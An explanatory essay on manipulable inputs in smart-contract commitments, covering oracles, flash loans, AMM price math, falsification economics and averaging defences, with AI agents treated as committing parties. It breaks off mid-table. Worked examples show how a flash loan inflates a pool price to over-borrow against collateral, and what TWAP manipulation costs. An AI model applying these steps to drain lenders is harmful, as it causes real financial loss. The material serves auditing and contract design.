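# Manipulable inputs in commitment code: price oracles, flash loans and the auditing of AI agents' contracts

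## How a commitment program depends on outside data

A commitment program is code that carries out a party's promise automatically, so that the party cannot simply change its mind. Most of the examples researchers have studied run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers maintained by many independent computers. A lending program holds a borrower's deposit and sells it if it loses too much value. A flight-insurance program pays when a plane lands late. Both depend on outside data, a market price or an arrival time. Anyone who can influence the price or the arrival time, sometimes including the party that made the promise, can influence what the program does without changing its code.

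The committing party is the one a commitment program binds, and the counterparty is the one that relies on the program. An input is any outside fact the program reads before it acts.

### Why a party would bind itself

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. A commitment is credible when others believe the party making it will follow through.

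Limiting your own options can strengthen your bargaining position. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he can honestly refuse to go higher, and a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller could find the third person and offer a small sum to cancel the bet.

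In his account, a promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves someone with an incentive to cheat. Promises often benefit the people who make them. For example, a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow.

The ordinary ways of making a binding commitment have limits. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts leave cases unspecified and cost money to enforce, and that reputation works only where others can monitor conduct and the players are patient. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that nobody knows how reliably an agent built on a language model responds to the threat of a lawsuit or damage to its reputation, and that if the commitment is a change to the agent's own weights, its user can shut the agent down. The paper considers software outside the agent, particularly smart contracts,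 more promising in the short term.

### What a smart contract adds

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. The network's computers run it exactly as written whenever someone sends it a transaction. It need not be a contract in the legal sense. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes the simplest use, in which agent A writes a contract that transfers a sum to agent B under certain conditions and puts it on the blockchain, where B can read and verify it before relying on it.

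*Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving a player a smart-contract move is equivalent to making that player the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one side publicly commits first and the other responds. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) considers players who can commit to conditional plans, in which each player's action depends on what the others do. With such plans, cooperation becomes an equilibrium even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player would normally gain by betraying the other.

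Language models have begun to make agreements of this sort in experiments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before playing a game of movement and trade over tiles. One version turned the agreement into a formal, machine-readable contract, while another kept the negotiation transcript unchanged.

In all of this work, the promise concerns moves inside a game, which are already on record when the promise is applied. Few promises outside a game concern only facts that are already on record.

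### Why the contract needs an oracle

Every computer in a blockchain network reruns each transaction and has to get the same result. *Oracles*, a developer guide on the website of Ethereum, the most widely used smart-contract blockchain, explains that this agreement could fail if contracts fetched data from the web. An exchange rate changes from one second to the next, so one computer might compute 3 and another 7 from the same code, and the network could no longer agree on its records. Contracts therefore work only with data already on the blockchain, and a person or program has to put outside data there first.

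An oracle is a service or mechanism that delivers outside data to a program on a blockchain. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (Beniiche, 2020) distinguishes the oracle from the data source, which the oracle queries before checking the answer and relaying it. An input can therefore go wrong in two places, as *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) describes. The data may be false at the source even if the oracle works perfectly, or the oracle may garble good data through malfunction, tampering or collusion.

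Better engineering helps with the relay and does little for the source. As Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain, an oracle can establish that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. (They add, reasonably, that a trustworthy source is often a good proxy for trustworthy data.)

Schelling pointed out that parties often cannot observe the thing they are bargaining about, so they tie the bargain to something they can observe. An employer who wants effort, for example, pays commission on sales. Everyone who uses a commitment program has to make this substitution. Lenders want to know whether they would get their money back, but the program that acts for them has only a price to go on. Most writing on the subject has ignored this gap. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*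 (2026) cites a review of 142 journal papers on blockchain applications, of which only 15% considered oracles and fewer than 10% discussed their limitations.

### The main kinds of oracle

A thermometer in a refrigerated lorry can report to a contract that pays the carrier if the cargo stays cold. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) observes that there may be no way to tell whether such a reading reflects real events, and that a blockchain by itself cannot establish whether a shipment took place. The reading can be wrong because the thermometer is faulty, or because a carrier that owns the thermometer has packed it in ice.

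**Signed reports.** Several data providers each look up a fact and sign a statement of it with a cryptographic key, and a contract combines the answers. Maker, a long-running lending system on Ethereum, collects market prices from a set of reporters and takes the median, so that one extreme report has little effect. Designs of this type assume a limit on the share of dishonest reporters; Allen and colleagues give less than one third as an example. The signatures show who made each report, but *Oracles* warns that if every reporter consults the same website, the network is no safer than a single reporter.

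Some questions, such as who won an election, have no data feed, so a program can rely on a vote by holders of a particular digital token. Voters stake tokens on an answer, the majority answer stands, and those who voted otherwise lose part of their stake to those who voted with the majority. The system rewards agreement, which matches accuracy only if voters check the facts. *Oracles* concedes that some will copy others or follow the majority without checking. Anyone can also gain votes by buying tokens.

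**Market pools.** A contract that needs a price can read it from an exchange on the same blockchain. Many of these exchanges are automated market makers, which are pools of two assets that set a price by formula from their own reserves. Take a pool that holds 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 200,000 dollar tokens, each worth a dollar. Under the most common formula, which keeps the product of the two reserves constant, its spot price (the price at one instant) is 2,000 dollars per ether. If someone pays in 200,000 dollar tokens and takes out 50 ether, the spot price jumps to 8,000, although nothing has happened to ether anywhere else. An ordinary trade can therefore change the price the contract reads, without anyone bribing a reporter or forging a signature.

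### A loan that rests on a price

A lending program, for example, needs an outside price to decide how much to lend and when to sell the borrower's collateral, an asset that the borrower hands over and loses if the loan goes bad. Blockchain lenders ask for collateral because they usually do not know who the borrower is and could not sue. Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ether as collateral when ether trades at $2,000, and borrows $15,000 that other people have deposited. The loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the collateral, is 15,000 / 20,000, or 75%. The program might refuse to lend beyond 75% and sell the collateral once the ratio passes 80%. If ether fell to $1,800, the ratio would rise to about 83% and the program would sell.

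The borrower is a committing party because it has promised to keep the loan covered. The program enforces this promise by taking the collateral when it no longer covers the loan. The counterparties are the people who lent the dollars.

A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower fails to repay it, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. A trader might borrow 200,000 dollar tokens, buy 100 ether at $2,000 on one exchange, sell them at $2,020 on another, repay the loan and keep $2,000 less fees. The lender runs almost no risk, so people with no capital of their own can borrow and trade very large sums within that one transaction.

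Now let the lending program take its price from the pool described above, and ignore fees. In a single transaction the borrower

1. takes a flash loan of 200,000 dollar tokens and buys 50 ether from the pool, which then quotes $8,000;
2. asks the lending program for more money, and the program values the 10 ether of collateral at $80,000 and lets the debt rise from $15,000 to $60,000, still 75%;
3. sells the 50 ether back to the pool for 200,000 dollar tokens and repays the flash loan.

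The pool's price returns to $2,000. The borrower has $60,000 and owes $60,000 against collateral worth $20,000, so it keeps the money and gives up the collateral. The lenders lose $40,000, even though every line of the program ran as its author intended.

### Checking f and checking x

A commitment program can be described as a function *f* with an input *x*. The counterparty checks that *f* does what the parties agreed and relies on it. The committing party can then make the promise worthless by changing *x* without changing *f*, even though the program still computes *f*(*x*) correctly.

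Auditing logic means checking whether the program, *f*, does the right thing for each input it might receive. Auditing inputs means asking where *x* comes from, who can change it, what the change would cost them and what they would gain. A successful logic audit is no evidence that the inputs are sound. Allen and colleagues sum up what a trusted computer certifies as Output = Program(Input), which holds even when the input is nonsense. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) makes the same point about currency exchange, where even an ideal, bug-free contract needs a rate from an oracle whose reliability nobody can ensure.

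Other failures look similar to the victim. In a coding error, *f* does something its author did not intend, such as rounding interest the wrong way. In a hidden exit, *f* contains a way out that its author intended and the counterparty missed, such as a function that lets the owner replace the code. With a stolen key, nothing is wrong with *f* or *x*, but a thief signs as someone else.

The line between manipulable inputs and coding errors is not sharp. The choice to read a spot price from a particular pool is written in the code, where a careful auditor will see it. But the auditor cannot tell from the code how small the pool is, or how small it will be next month if depositors move their money elsewhere.

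Chainlink, a company that sells price feeds, distinguishes manipulated markets from faulty oracles in *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits*. Suppose an asset would trade at $100 if left alone. If somebody drives the market to $200 and the oracle reports $200, Chainlink considers the oracle to have worked correctly. If the market stays at $100 and the oracle reports $70, the oracle has failed. This definition suits a seller of oracles, but it is useful because the two problems need different remedies, and a more accurate oracle does not fix a manipulated market. The two can also overlap. If an oracle reads three low-volume exchanges and ignores the two that carry 85% of the trading, somebody can push the price on those three while the wider market stays put.

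### Who can move the input

The main concern is that the committing party may itself manipulate the data. A borrower can push up the price of its collateral to borrow more than the collateral supports, as above, or to delay a forced sale when the collateral no longer covers the debt. The carrier with the iced thermometer likewise benefits from a false reading.

The counterparty has the opposite interest. A lender that also trades can push down the price of the collateral so the program seizes the deposit of a borrower who has kept every promise. This may be the worse danger for commitments that carry threats, because they are only as safe as the signals that trigger them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes Perimeter, the Soviet system built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated, which left little chance to call anything back once triggered.

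Third parties with no stake in the promise can also manipulate the data. They carried out many of the recorded attacks on blockchain lending and trading. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* cites losses of over $400 million in 41 oracle manipulations in 2022. Some of these attackers do take out a loan, but they open it seconds before the manipulation and never mean to repay it.

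Attacks by outsiders are still good evidence of what is possible. If a stranger with a flash loan can move an input, so can the party that made the promise, which often has more time to prepare and may have helped choose the program's oracle. These attacks are much weaker evidence of how often committing parties would manipulate an input, because an anonymous thief has no reputation to protect, while a company, or an AI agent acting for one, may have to worry about losing customers, damaging its name or being taken to court.

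## Theory: how much a promise is worth when its maker can influence the evidence

A party that can manipulate an input to its promise can escape the promise, so the promise binds it only to the extent that the manipulation is expensive. Economists studied this problem long before smart contracts existed, mostly in insurance, executive pay and futures markets.

Schelling observed that any loophole an opponent can see weakens a commitment. He was writing about threats, but the same reasoning applies to promises. A loophole that the counterparty sees harms the committing party, because nobody will rely on its word, while one that the counterparty misses harms the counterparty. The committing party therefore has good reason to close obvious loopholes and much less reason to close those that are easy to miss, such as a price feed that someone could manipulate for a small sum.

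*Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement* (Lacker, 1989) models the enforcer as an imaginary facility, the only one that can force transfers and check all private information. The parties record instructions in advance, and if somebody invokes the facility, it reads them and moves the money. A smart contract does much of this job, but it cannot check private information.

### Reading the other side's code

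A program can read another program, which makes some surprising agreements possible. In one version of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Without a binding agreement, both defect and get 1.

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Neither player gains by switching, so both cooperate in equilibrium.

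Tennenholtz also proved the general result that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. The shared program specifies each player's part and a punishment for any player whose text differs. Its instructions can depend on which player it is acting for, so identical text can require different actions from different players.

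Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria very brittle and study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text. Such a program responds the same way to opponents that act the same, even if their texts differ. *Conditional Recall* adds that a player may be unable to inspect the other's code fully, or the code may change after the inspection.

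Even perfect inspection would leave a gap, because the programs in Tennenholtz's proofs respond only to program text and to which player they act for. Suppose that under the shared program, player 2 cooperates, and player 1 cooperates unless a price feed reads above 100. Such clauses are ordinary, since a supplier might want to be excused if the cost of its materials doubles. If player 1 pushes the feed to 101, the two texts still match, so neither program punishes anyone. Player 1's program defects, and player 1 gets 5 while player 2 gets 0.

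Running player 1's program in advance would not have helped much, because a simulation would show that it cooperates at 99 and defects at 101, but not which number the feed will report. Player 1 gains 2 by defecting, so the agreement holds only if moving the feed costs at least 2.

### How much a bond deters

The same reasoning gives a general condition, which is plain arithmetic and not a published result. A committing party posts a bond *B*, which the program hands to the counterparty if the input shows a breach. The party gains *g* by breaking its promise. It can try to falsify the input at a manipulation cost *c*, and succeeds with probability *p*. Assume for now that the party cares only about its average winnings and has no reputation to lose.

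A party that breaks its promise and leaves the input alone loses its bond, *B*. If it falsifies the input instead, it pays *c* and still loses the bond with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that the falsification succeeds. Its expected loss from a breach is therefore the lesser of *B* and *c* + (1 − *p*)*B*, and the bond deters a breach only if the gain from it, *g*, is no larger than that loss.

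If a promise is backed by a bond of 100, and its maker can spend 10 to manipulate the evidence with a 90% chance of success, the expected cost of breaking the promise is 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. The bond therefore deters only gains up to 20, although it appears to deter gains up to 100.

| Bond *B* | Manipulation cost *c* | Chance of success *p* | Largest gain the bond deters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
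| 100 | falsification impossible | – | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 20 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.9 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Doubling the bond adds only 10 to the deterrent, because the party expects to lose just a tenth of whatever it posts. To deter a gain of 100, it would have to post 900. If falsification always works, the size of the bond makes no difference, provided the bond is larger than the manipulation cost. Making falsification harder, or more likely to fail, strengthens the deterrent much more than raising the bond does.

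A fine for anyone caught falsifying evidence deters manipulation in the same way as a larger bond, without tying up money beforehand. If every failed attempt also brings a fine *F*, the cost of breaking the promise rises to *c* + (1 − *p*)(*B* + *F*). *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models an employer who monitors workers through AI-generated signals. The baseline version assumes that workers cannot manipulate the signals. Another version adds a manipulation cost and an expected fine, and concludes that high enough penalties stop manipulation. Fines are difficult to collect, however, when the party making the promise is an anonymous blockchain account.

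Schelling suggested another remedy, which is to divide a large bargain into small consecutive ones so that neither side ever has much to gain by cheating. If a party could gain 100 by cheating on one large job, the bond of 100 above does not deter it. If the parties split the work into ten stages and the bond backs each one, the gain per stage is 10 and the bond does deter cheating. This works only if the party has to falsify the input again at every stage, and one tampered thermometer could cover all ten.

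### Hiding a breach and manufacturing an excuse

The condition above describes a party that has already broken its promise and wants to hide it, like the carrier with the iced thermometer. A party can also use manipulation to bring about the event that releases it from its promise, and the bond gives no protection against this.

Suppose a program enforces a supplier's promise to deliver at a fixed price unless an index of material costs passes some level. Delivery has become unprofitable, and escaping it would be worth 15 to the supplier. The supplier spends 10 on an attempt to push the index past that level, with a 90% chance of success. If the attempt fails, the supplier has lost the 10 and must still deliver. On average the attempt earns 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5.

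The supplier never breaches, so its bond of 100 is not at risk, and a larger bond would change nothing. The attempt is profitable whenever *g* is greater than *c*/*p*, which is about 11 with these numbers, while the threshold for the hidden breach is 20.

A party that plans to hide a breach can sometimes get the same favorable odds by falsifying the evidence before it breaches. If the carrier tampers with the thermometer first and turns off the refrigeration only after seeing the false reading, it risks the cost of tampering but not the bond. On a blockchain, a party can put every step into one transaction that the network cancels if any step fails, so a failed attempt costs little more than the transaction fee. It therefore matters whether a party must commit to a breach before it knows that the falsification will work.

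The two kinds of manipulation also leave different evidence. A hidden breach concerns the party's own conduct, which only that party may be measuring, but the counterparty often finds out later, for example when it opens a lorry full of spoiled fish. An excuse usually concerns a public fact that outsiders can check. But if a supplier moved a market index to create the excuse, the index really did pass the agreed level, so the counterparty has to prove why it moved. A larger bond and better inspection help against hidden breaches. Against manufactured excuses, the counterparty needs an input that is expensive to move, a penalty for trying to move it, or a delay before the release takes effect, so that the party has to hold the input at the manipulated level for longer.

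### One input, many contracts

Manipulating an input costs the same no matter how many contracts use it, but the gain grows with each contract. Suppose the supplier has identical contracts with ten customers, and escaping each is worth 5. With only one contract, manipulating the index would earn 4.5 on average and cost 10, so the supplier would leave it alone. With ten, it earns 45 on average and still costs 10. A customer who examined only its own contract would wrongly conclude that the contract was safe.

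Bonds partly offset this for hidden breaches, because a party that breaks ten promises puts ten bonds at risk. With a bond of 100 on each contract, the bonds deter breaches that gain up to 20 per contract when there is one contract, and up to 11 when there are ten. This threshold never falls below 10, however many contracts there are.

The party need not have made the other promises itself, because it can buy contracts from strangers that pay out when the input moves. Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma (2014) remark in *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* that anyone with enough money can move a price, but that doing so at a profit is difficult. Contracts whose payouts depend on the price can provide that profit. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) find signs of this in a small betting contract on the price of Bitcoin in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*.

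This is awkward for a counterparty because its own contract does not determine *g*. A promise that nobody had reason to escape in March can be worth escaping in June because other people have since written contracts on the same index.

### Contracts that leave little reason to falsify

The parties can also change how strongly the contract responds to the input. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers two people who share risk. One has a fixed income and cares only about average income. The other has a random income, dislikes risk, and can pay to falsify what others see of that income. If falsification were impossible, the first person would bear all the risk.

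Lacker and Weinberg find that, for a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that gives no reason to falsify ignores income across a range of low values. Above that range its terms rise with income, but by less than a dollar for each dollar of income. The response has to be weak to keep faking unprofitable. For example, if faking a dollar of income costs 30 cents, a contract whose payments change by 50 cents per dollar makes faking profitable, and one whose payments change by 20 cents does not. The drawback is that the second person keeps risk that the first would gladly have taken.

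Lacker and Weinberg also show that the best contract overall may involve some falsification, though not when income is at its highest.

Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, studies the same question about effort. An entrepreneur raises money from an investor, chooses how hard to work, and sees the profit first. The entrepreneur can then secretly destroy some of the profit for free, or borrow money to add to it. The investor sees only the resulting figure.

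Suppose the investor offers a bonus of 50 if profit reaches 100, and the entrepreneur can borrow secretly at 10%. With a true profit of 70, the entrepreneur borrows 30, shows 100, collects 50 and repays 33, which leaves 17. If the investor had instead promised 17 for a profit of 70, the entrepreneur would be just as well off and have the same reason to work, and nobody would have wasted 3 on interest. Lauzier proves that this replacement always works when the cost of manipulation is proportional to its size. The best contract is then manipulation-proof, and preventing manipulation doesn't weaken the entrepreneur's incentive to work.

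This can fail when the cost of a manipulation rises more than proportionally with its size. Suppose profit can be 10, 14 or 18, and it costs 5 to fake a profit one step higher and 15 to fake one two steps higher. A manipulation-proof contract can pay at most 5 more for each step, so the top result earns at most 10 more than the bottom one. Under a contract that pays 15 at the top and nothing otherwise, the entrepreneur gains from faking only when profit is in the middle. If hard work raises the chance of the top result from 50% to 90%, and profit almost never lands in the middle, hard work raises the entrepreneur's expected pay by at most about 4 under the manipulation-proof contract and by about 6 under the other. An entrepreneur whose effort costs 5 will therefore work hard only under the second contract.

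Lauzier proves that cases of this sort exist under a common assumption about how effort affects profit, but not how often they occur. In earlier work by Crocker and Slemrod, which Lauzier reviews, small lies have little downside, and the only pay scheme that prevents manipulation is a flat wage, which gives no reason to work.

Of the economic models, these come closest to describing a party that undoes its own promise, because the person who falsifies the evidence is the person the contract is meant to bind. They also give a reason to avoid sharp thresholds, which are common in commitment programs. If a program seizes all of a borrower's collateral when the loan passes 80% of the collateral's value, a borrower at 80.5% has a great deal to gain from moving the price by less than 1%. Selling a little more collateral with each further point would make small manipulations less rewarding, but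 the program would also respond more slowly when a borrower was really in trouble.

### Settling a contract on a market price

A futures contract fixes a price today for something that will change hands later. Under cash settlement, nobody delivers the goods. Instead, one party pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price on the final day. The contract's seller has promised to pay if the price rises, so it can reduce what it owes by pushing the price down. Cash settlement therefore closely resembles a commitment program that reads a price.

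*Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"* (Kumar and Seppi, 1992) shows, in a model with two trading periods and some traders better informed than others about the asset's value, that a trader with no special information can profit by taking a futures position and then trading the asset itself to move the settlement price. Cash settlement doesn't prevent this, although it does stop traders from buying up the supply and squeezing sellers who have to deliver. Suppose a trader holds futures on 10,000 barrels of oil, buys 500 barrels just before settlement, and raises the price by 50 cents. The futures pay an extra $5,000. If the trader later resells the 500 barrels at a loss of 60 cents each, the manipulation has cost $300.

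Kumar and Seppi find that profits from manipulation fall to zero as the number of manipulators grows. This is less reassuring for a commitment program than for a futures market, because a single promise may give only one party a reason to manipulate the input, leaving no rivals to compete away its profit.

Returning to physical delivery does not remove the problem either. *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) proves that, for any cash-settled contract, it is possible to design a delivery contract that is harder for a large buyer to corner but easier for large sellers to manipulate. A counterparty that replaces one input with another should check who can more easily manipulate the new one.

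Benchmark design is the study of how to compute a reference figure that resists manipulation. Dai and colleagues cite Duffie and Dworczak (2021) as an example, and their own model points to two remedies. The contract can run for longer, so that more ordinary trading affects the price before settlement and a push of a given size is less likely to decide the outcome. It can also settle on an average price. If the contract reads a 60-second average, a push that lasts only the final ten seconds moves the figure by a sixth as much as it would move the last price.

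Averaging is a disadvantage for a program that must act quickly. A lender that uses an hourly average price during a crash will overvalue the collateral until the average catches up, and borrowers can exploit that delay.

### What if the counterparty already knows?

One objection is that this does not harm a counterparty who understands it. If a bond of 100 deters no more than a bond of 20 whose evidence cannot be falsified, the counterparty can value the larger bond as if it were the smaller one and pay accordingly.

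The objection holds up well for a simple bet. Suppose a contract pays the buyer $1 if a price closes above some level. The chance of this is 50%, but both sides know that the seller will push it down to 40%. The buyer offers 40 cents instead of 50 and gets fair value. The seller receives 10 cents less at the start, pays out 10 cents less on average, and also pays for the push, so it would have done better if it could have proved that it couldn't manipulate the price.

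When the promise is to do something useful, falsifiable evidence can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose a client would pay up to 150 for a year of software maintenance that costs a contractor 60 to provide, so the deal would create 90 for them to divide. If nobody can falsify the evidence, a bond of 100 secures the promise, since shirking saves the contractor 60 but loses it 100. If the contractor can falsify the evidence on the terms above, shirking costs it only 20, so it will shirk. The client knows this and values the promise at 10, for the one-in-ten chance of collecting the bond. No contractor will sign for 10, because the promise costs 60 to keep and 20 to break. The deal is not made and the 90 is lost, although nobody has cheated. A client that cannot tell which contractors would falsify evidence also turns away those who never would.

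*Test Design under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021) shows that discounting does not stop falsification either. In its model, an agent wants approval, and a receiver relies on a test to approve only good candidates. The agent can pay to falsify what goes into the test. If the receiver cannot see the falsification, it discounts the result by the amount it expects. An honest agent gets the same discount as one who cheats, so honesty puts it at a disadvantage. When the agent's quality can take any value in a range, the test that serves the receiver best leads the agent to falsify, sometimes at great expense. A test that gives no reason to falsify is better for the agent, but it too is inefficient.

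The result changes if the receiver can see how much the agent falsifies before making its decision, because more falsification then lowers the value of a good grade. In a version with only good and bad candidates, Skreta and Perez-Richet design a test with many passing grades in which this loss exactly cancels the agent's gain from cheating. Their test is efficient and gives the receiver at least half of what it would get with perfect information, even when falsification is free. By this reasoning, a counterparty gains more from seeing attempts to move an input than from correctly guessing how often they happen. A blockchain's public record shows many such attempts, but this helps only if somebody can respond before the program pays.

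In a market, a correct discount for possible manipulation can also hurt people who don't manipulate. In Dai and colleagues' model, the dealers who set the asset's price suspect that late purchases may be manipulation, so they move the price less in response. This limits the manipulator, whose best strategy is to push the price only some of the time. It also means that an ordinary buyer of the betting contract, who pays the same price as the manipulator but doesn't push, collects less on average. The manipulator and the contract's dealer share what the ordinary buyer loses. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang 2019) studies traders who hedge risk with futures and shows that manipulation can leave all of them worse off, in which case redistributing the profits would not make up for the damage.

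Threats lose the most when inputs can be manipulated, because the target doesn't pay for a threat and so can't respond by paying less. It can only believe the threat or ignore it. Schelling noted that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would like to undo it, since carrying it out hurts them both. If a program will carry out the threat when an input reaches some value, both sides then want to keep the input from reaching it, and they could share the cost of doing so. A target that expects this has little reason to take the threat seriously.

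## What it costs to move a price or a reported fact

How well a bond deters depends heavily on *c*, the cost of manipulation. When a program takes its price from an automated market maker, the counterparty can calculate *c* in advance, because the pool's formula determines how far any trade moves the price.

### Moving a pool's price

Suppose a pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars. Ignoring fees, the constant-product formula requires every trade to leave *x* × *y* unchanged, and the spot price is *y*/*x*. A trader who wants to multiply the price by *m* needs new reserves *x*′ and *y*′ such that

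*x*′*y*′ = *xy* and *y*′/*x*′ = *m* × *y*/*x*.

Multiplying the two equations gives *y*′² = *my*², so *y*′ = *y*√*m*. The trader must therefore pay in *y*(√*m* − 1) dollars and takes out *x*(1 − 1/√*m*) tokens.

In a pool of 1,000 tokens and $2,000,000, the price is $2,000 per token. Doubling it takes $2,000,000 × (√2 − 1), or about $828,000, for which the trader receives 293 tokens. The pool then holds 707 tokens and $2,828,000, so the price is $4,000.

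The trader has now paid an average of $2,828 each for tokens that sell elsewhere for $2,000, and would lose about $243,000 by selling them there. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) defines the cost of manipulation as this loss and gives the formula *y*(√*m* + 1/√*m* − 2). *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) had derived the same formula for Uniswap, an exchange made up of such pools.

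But the trader can avoid nearly all the loss by selling the tokens straight back to the pool. Without fees, the trader would get back exactly what it paid. With a 0.3% fee on each trade, the round trip costs about $5,000. If the pool adds the fees to its reserves, the loss is nearer $3,500, because the trader recovers part of the first fee when it sells. *From Means to Medians* (2025) shows that the cost of a round trip rises less than proportionally with the distortion. A round trip that quadruples the price costs about $12,000, only 2.4 times as much as one that doubles it.

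### What a borrower gains

Suppose a lending program reads this pool's spot price and lends up to 75% of the value of a borrower's collateral. A borrower has deposited 500 tokens, worth $1m at the true price, so it can borrow $750,000. While the pool quotes $4,000, the program values the collateral at $2m and lends $1.5m. The borrower then restores the price, keeps the $1.5m and abandons collateral worth $1m, having spent about $5,000 to gain $500,000.

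The borrower profits from default once 0.75 × *m* is more than 1, that is, once it can inflate the price by more than a third. The sum it can borrow grows in proportion to *m*, while the money needed to move the price grows only with √*m*, so the borrower has reason to keep pushing the price up until the program has no more dollars to lend. Attackers took money from the lenders bZx and YieldBlox by inflating the price of collateral in this way.

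With a flash loan, the borrower needs only enough money for the fees, rather than $828,000 of its own for a few seconds. *SecPLF* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes flash loans as costing the user no more than the transaction fee, though some lenders also charge a small percentage. Flash loans let many more people carry out the attack, but they don't change the cost of moving the price.

The attacker does not need to own collateral beforehand. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who uses a flash loan to buy tokens from a pool, deposits them as collateral at the inflated price, and borrows more than the flash loan. In the pool above, the 293 tokens would seem to be worth about $1,172,000 and would support a loan of $879,000. After repaying the $828,000, the attacker keeps about $50,000, less fees. This version works only if the inflated price is at least 1.78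 times the true price. A borrower who has already deposited 500 tokens does better, so here a party undoing its own promise has an advantage over a stranger.

Arora and colleagues propose that a lending program record each price it uses and reject the next one if it differs by more than the smallest change that would make an attack profitable. In this example that would be a rise of a third. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) points out that when the market really does jump, a program with such a cap goes on using a wrong price.

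### Averaging over time

A time-weighted average price (TWAP) is a price averaged over a window of time. A program that reads one is safe from an attack that begins and ends in a single transaction. According to the technical paper for the second version of Uniswap, each pool keeps a running total of its price multiplied by the number of seconds the price has lasted. The pool updates this total at the start of a block (a batch of transactions, which Ethereum adds every 12 seconds), before that block's trades. The half-hour average is the current total minus the total half an hour ago, divided by 1,800 seconds. A price that jumps and returns within one transaction never enters the total.

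To affect the average, an attacker has to leave the price distorted at the end of a block. Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets, can then trade against the attacker. If a token is priced at $4,000 in the pool and $2,000 elsewhere, an arbitrageur can buy it elsewhere and sell it to the pool until the two prices match. The attacker is left holding tokens it overpaid for.

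An attacker can double a half-hour average, which covers 150 blocks, by doubling the price in every block. If arbitrageurs restore the price after each block, the attacker loses about $243,000 per block, or $36.4m in all.

A cheaper method is to distort the price enormously in one block and leave the other blocks alone. *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022), by the smart contract auditor ChainSecurity, describes this method, which comes from a paper by Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer on attacks against time-weighted average prices (TWAPs). To double a 150-block average, the price in that one block must be 151 times the true price, because (149 + 151)/150 = 2. In the example pool, the attacker spends $22.6m and receives 919 tokens worth $1.8m, a loss of about $20.7m.

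The single spike is cheaper because the cost of raising a pool's price grows unevenly. Müller and colleagues show that each further rise of the same size costs more than the last until the price has tripled, and less after that, so an attacker who has gone that far has a reason to continue.

For small distortions, however, holding the price costs less than a single spike. Uniswap's developer guide estimates the cost of moving a one-hour average by 5% as the cost of moving the price by 5% in every block for an hour, which would be about $357,000 in the example pool. A single spike would need a price 16 times too high and would cost $4.5m. The guide also states that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the length of the window, but this is true only for an attacker who holds the price. An attacker who wants to double the average pays less for a spike once the window exceeds about 33 blocks,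 and the cost of the spike then grows roughly with the square root of the window. Lengthening the window from half an hour to two hours raises that cost from $20.7m to $45m, while the cost of holding the price quadruples.

To gain by defaulting, a borrower needs a price at least a third too high, and keeping a 150-block average that high costs about $6.2m in this pool. A lender can therefore make the attack unprofitable by never letting the program have more than $6m to lend, as long as the pool stays as deep as it is and arbitrageurs keep correcting its price.

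### Other ways to average

The third version of Uniswap uses a geometric average, which multiplies the 150 prices together and takes the 150th root. An attacker who distorted only one block would have to push its price to 2¹⁵⁰ times the true price to double the average, which no amount of money could do. The cheapest method is to spread the distortion evenly over the window, so the cost returns to $36.4m.

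A median, the middle price in the window, also ignores a single extreme block. But a reply in the forum discussion *Median prices as alternative to TWAP* argues that a median is about 50% cheaper to manipulate over many blocks, because an attacker needs to control only about half the window. The arithmetic for the example pool is consistent with this.

| What the program reads | How the attacker doubles it | Cost |
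| --- | --- | --- |
| Spot price | Buys and sells back in one transaction | about $5,000 |
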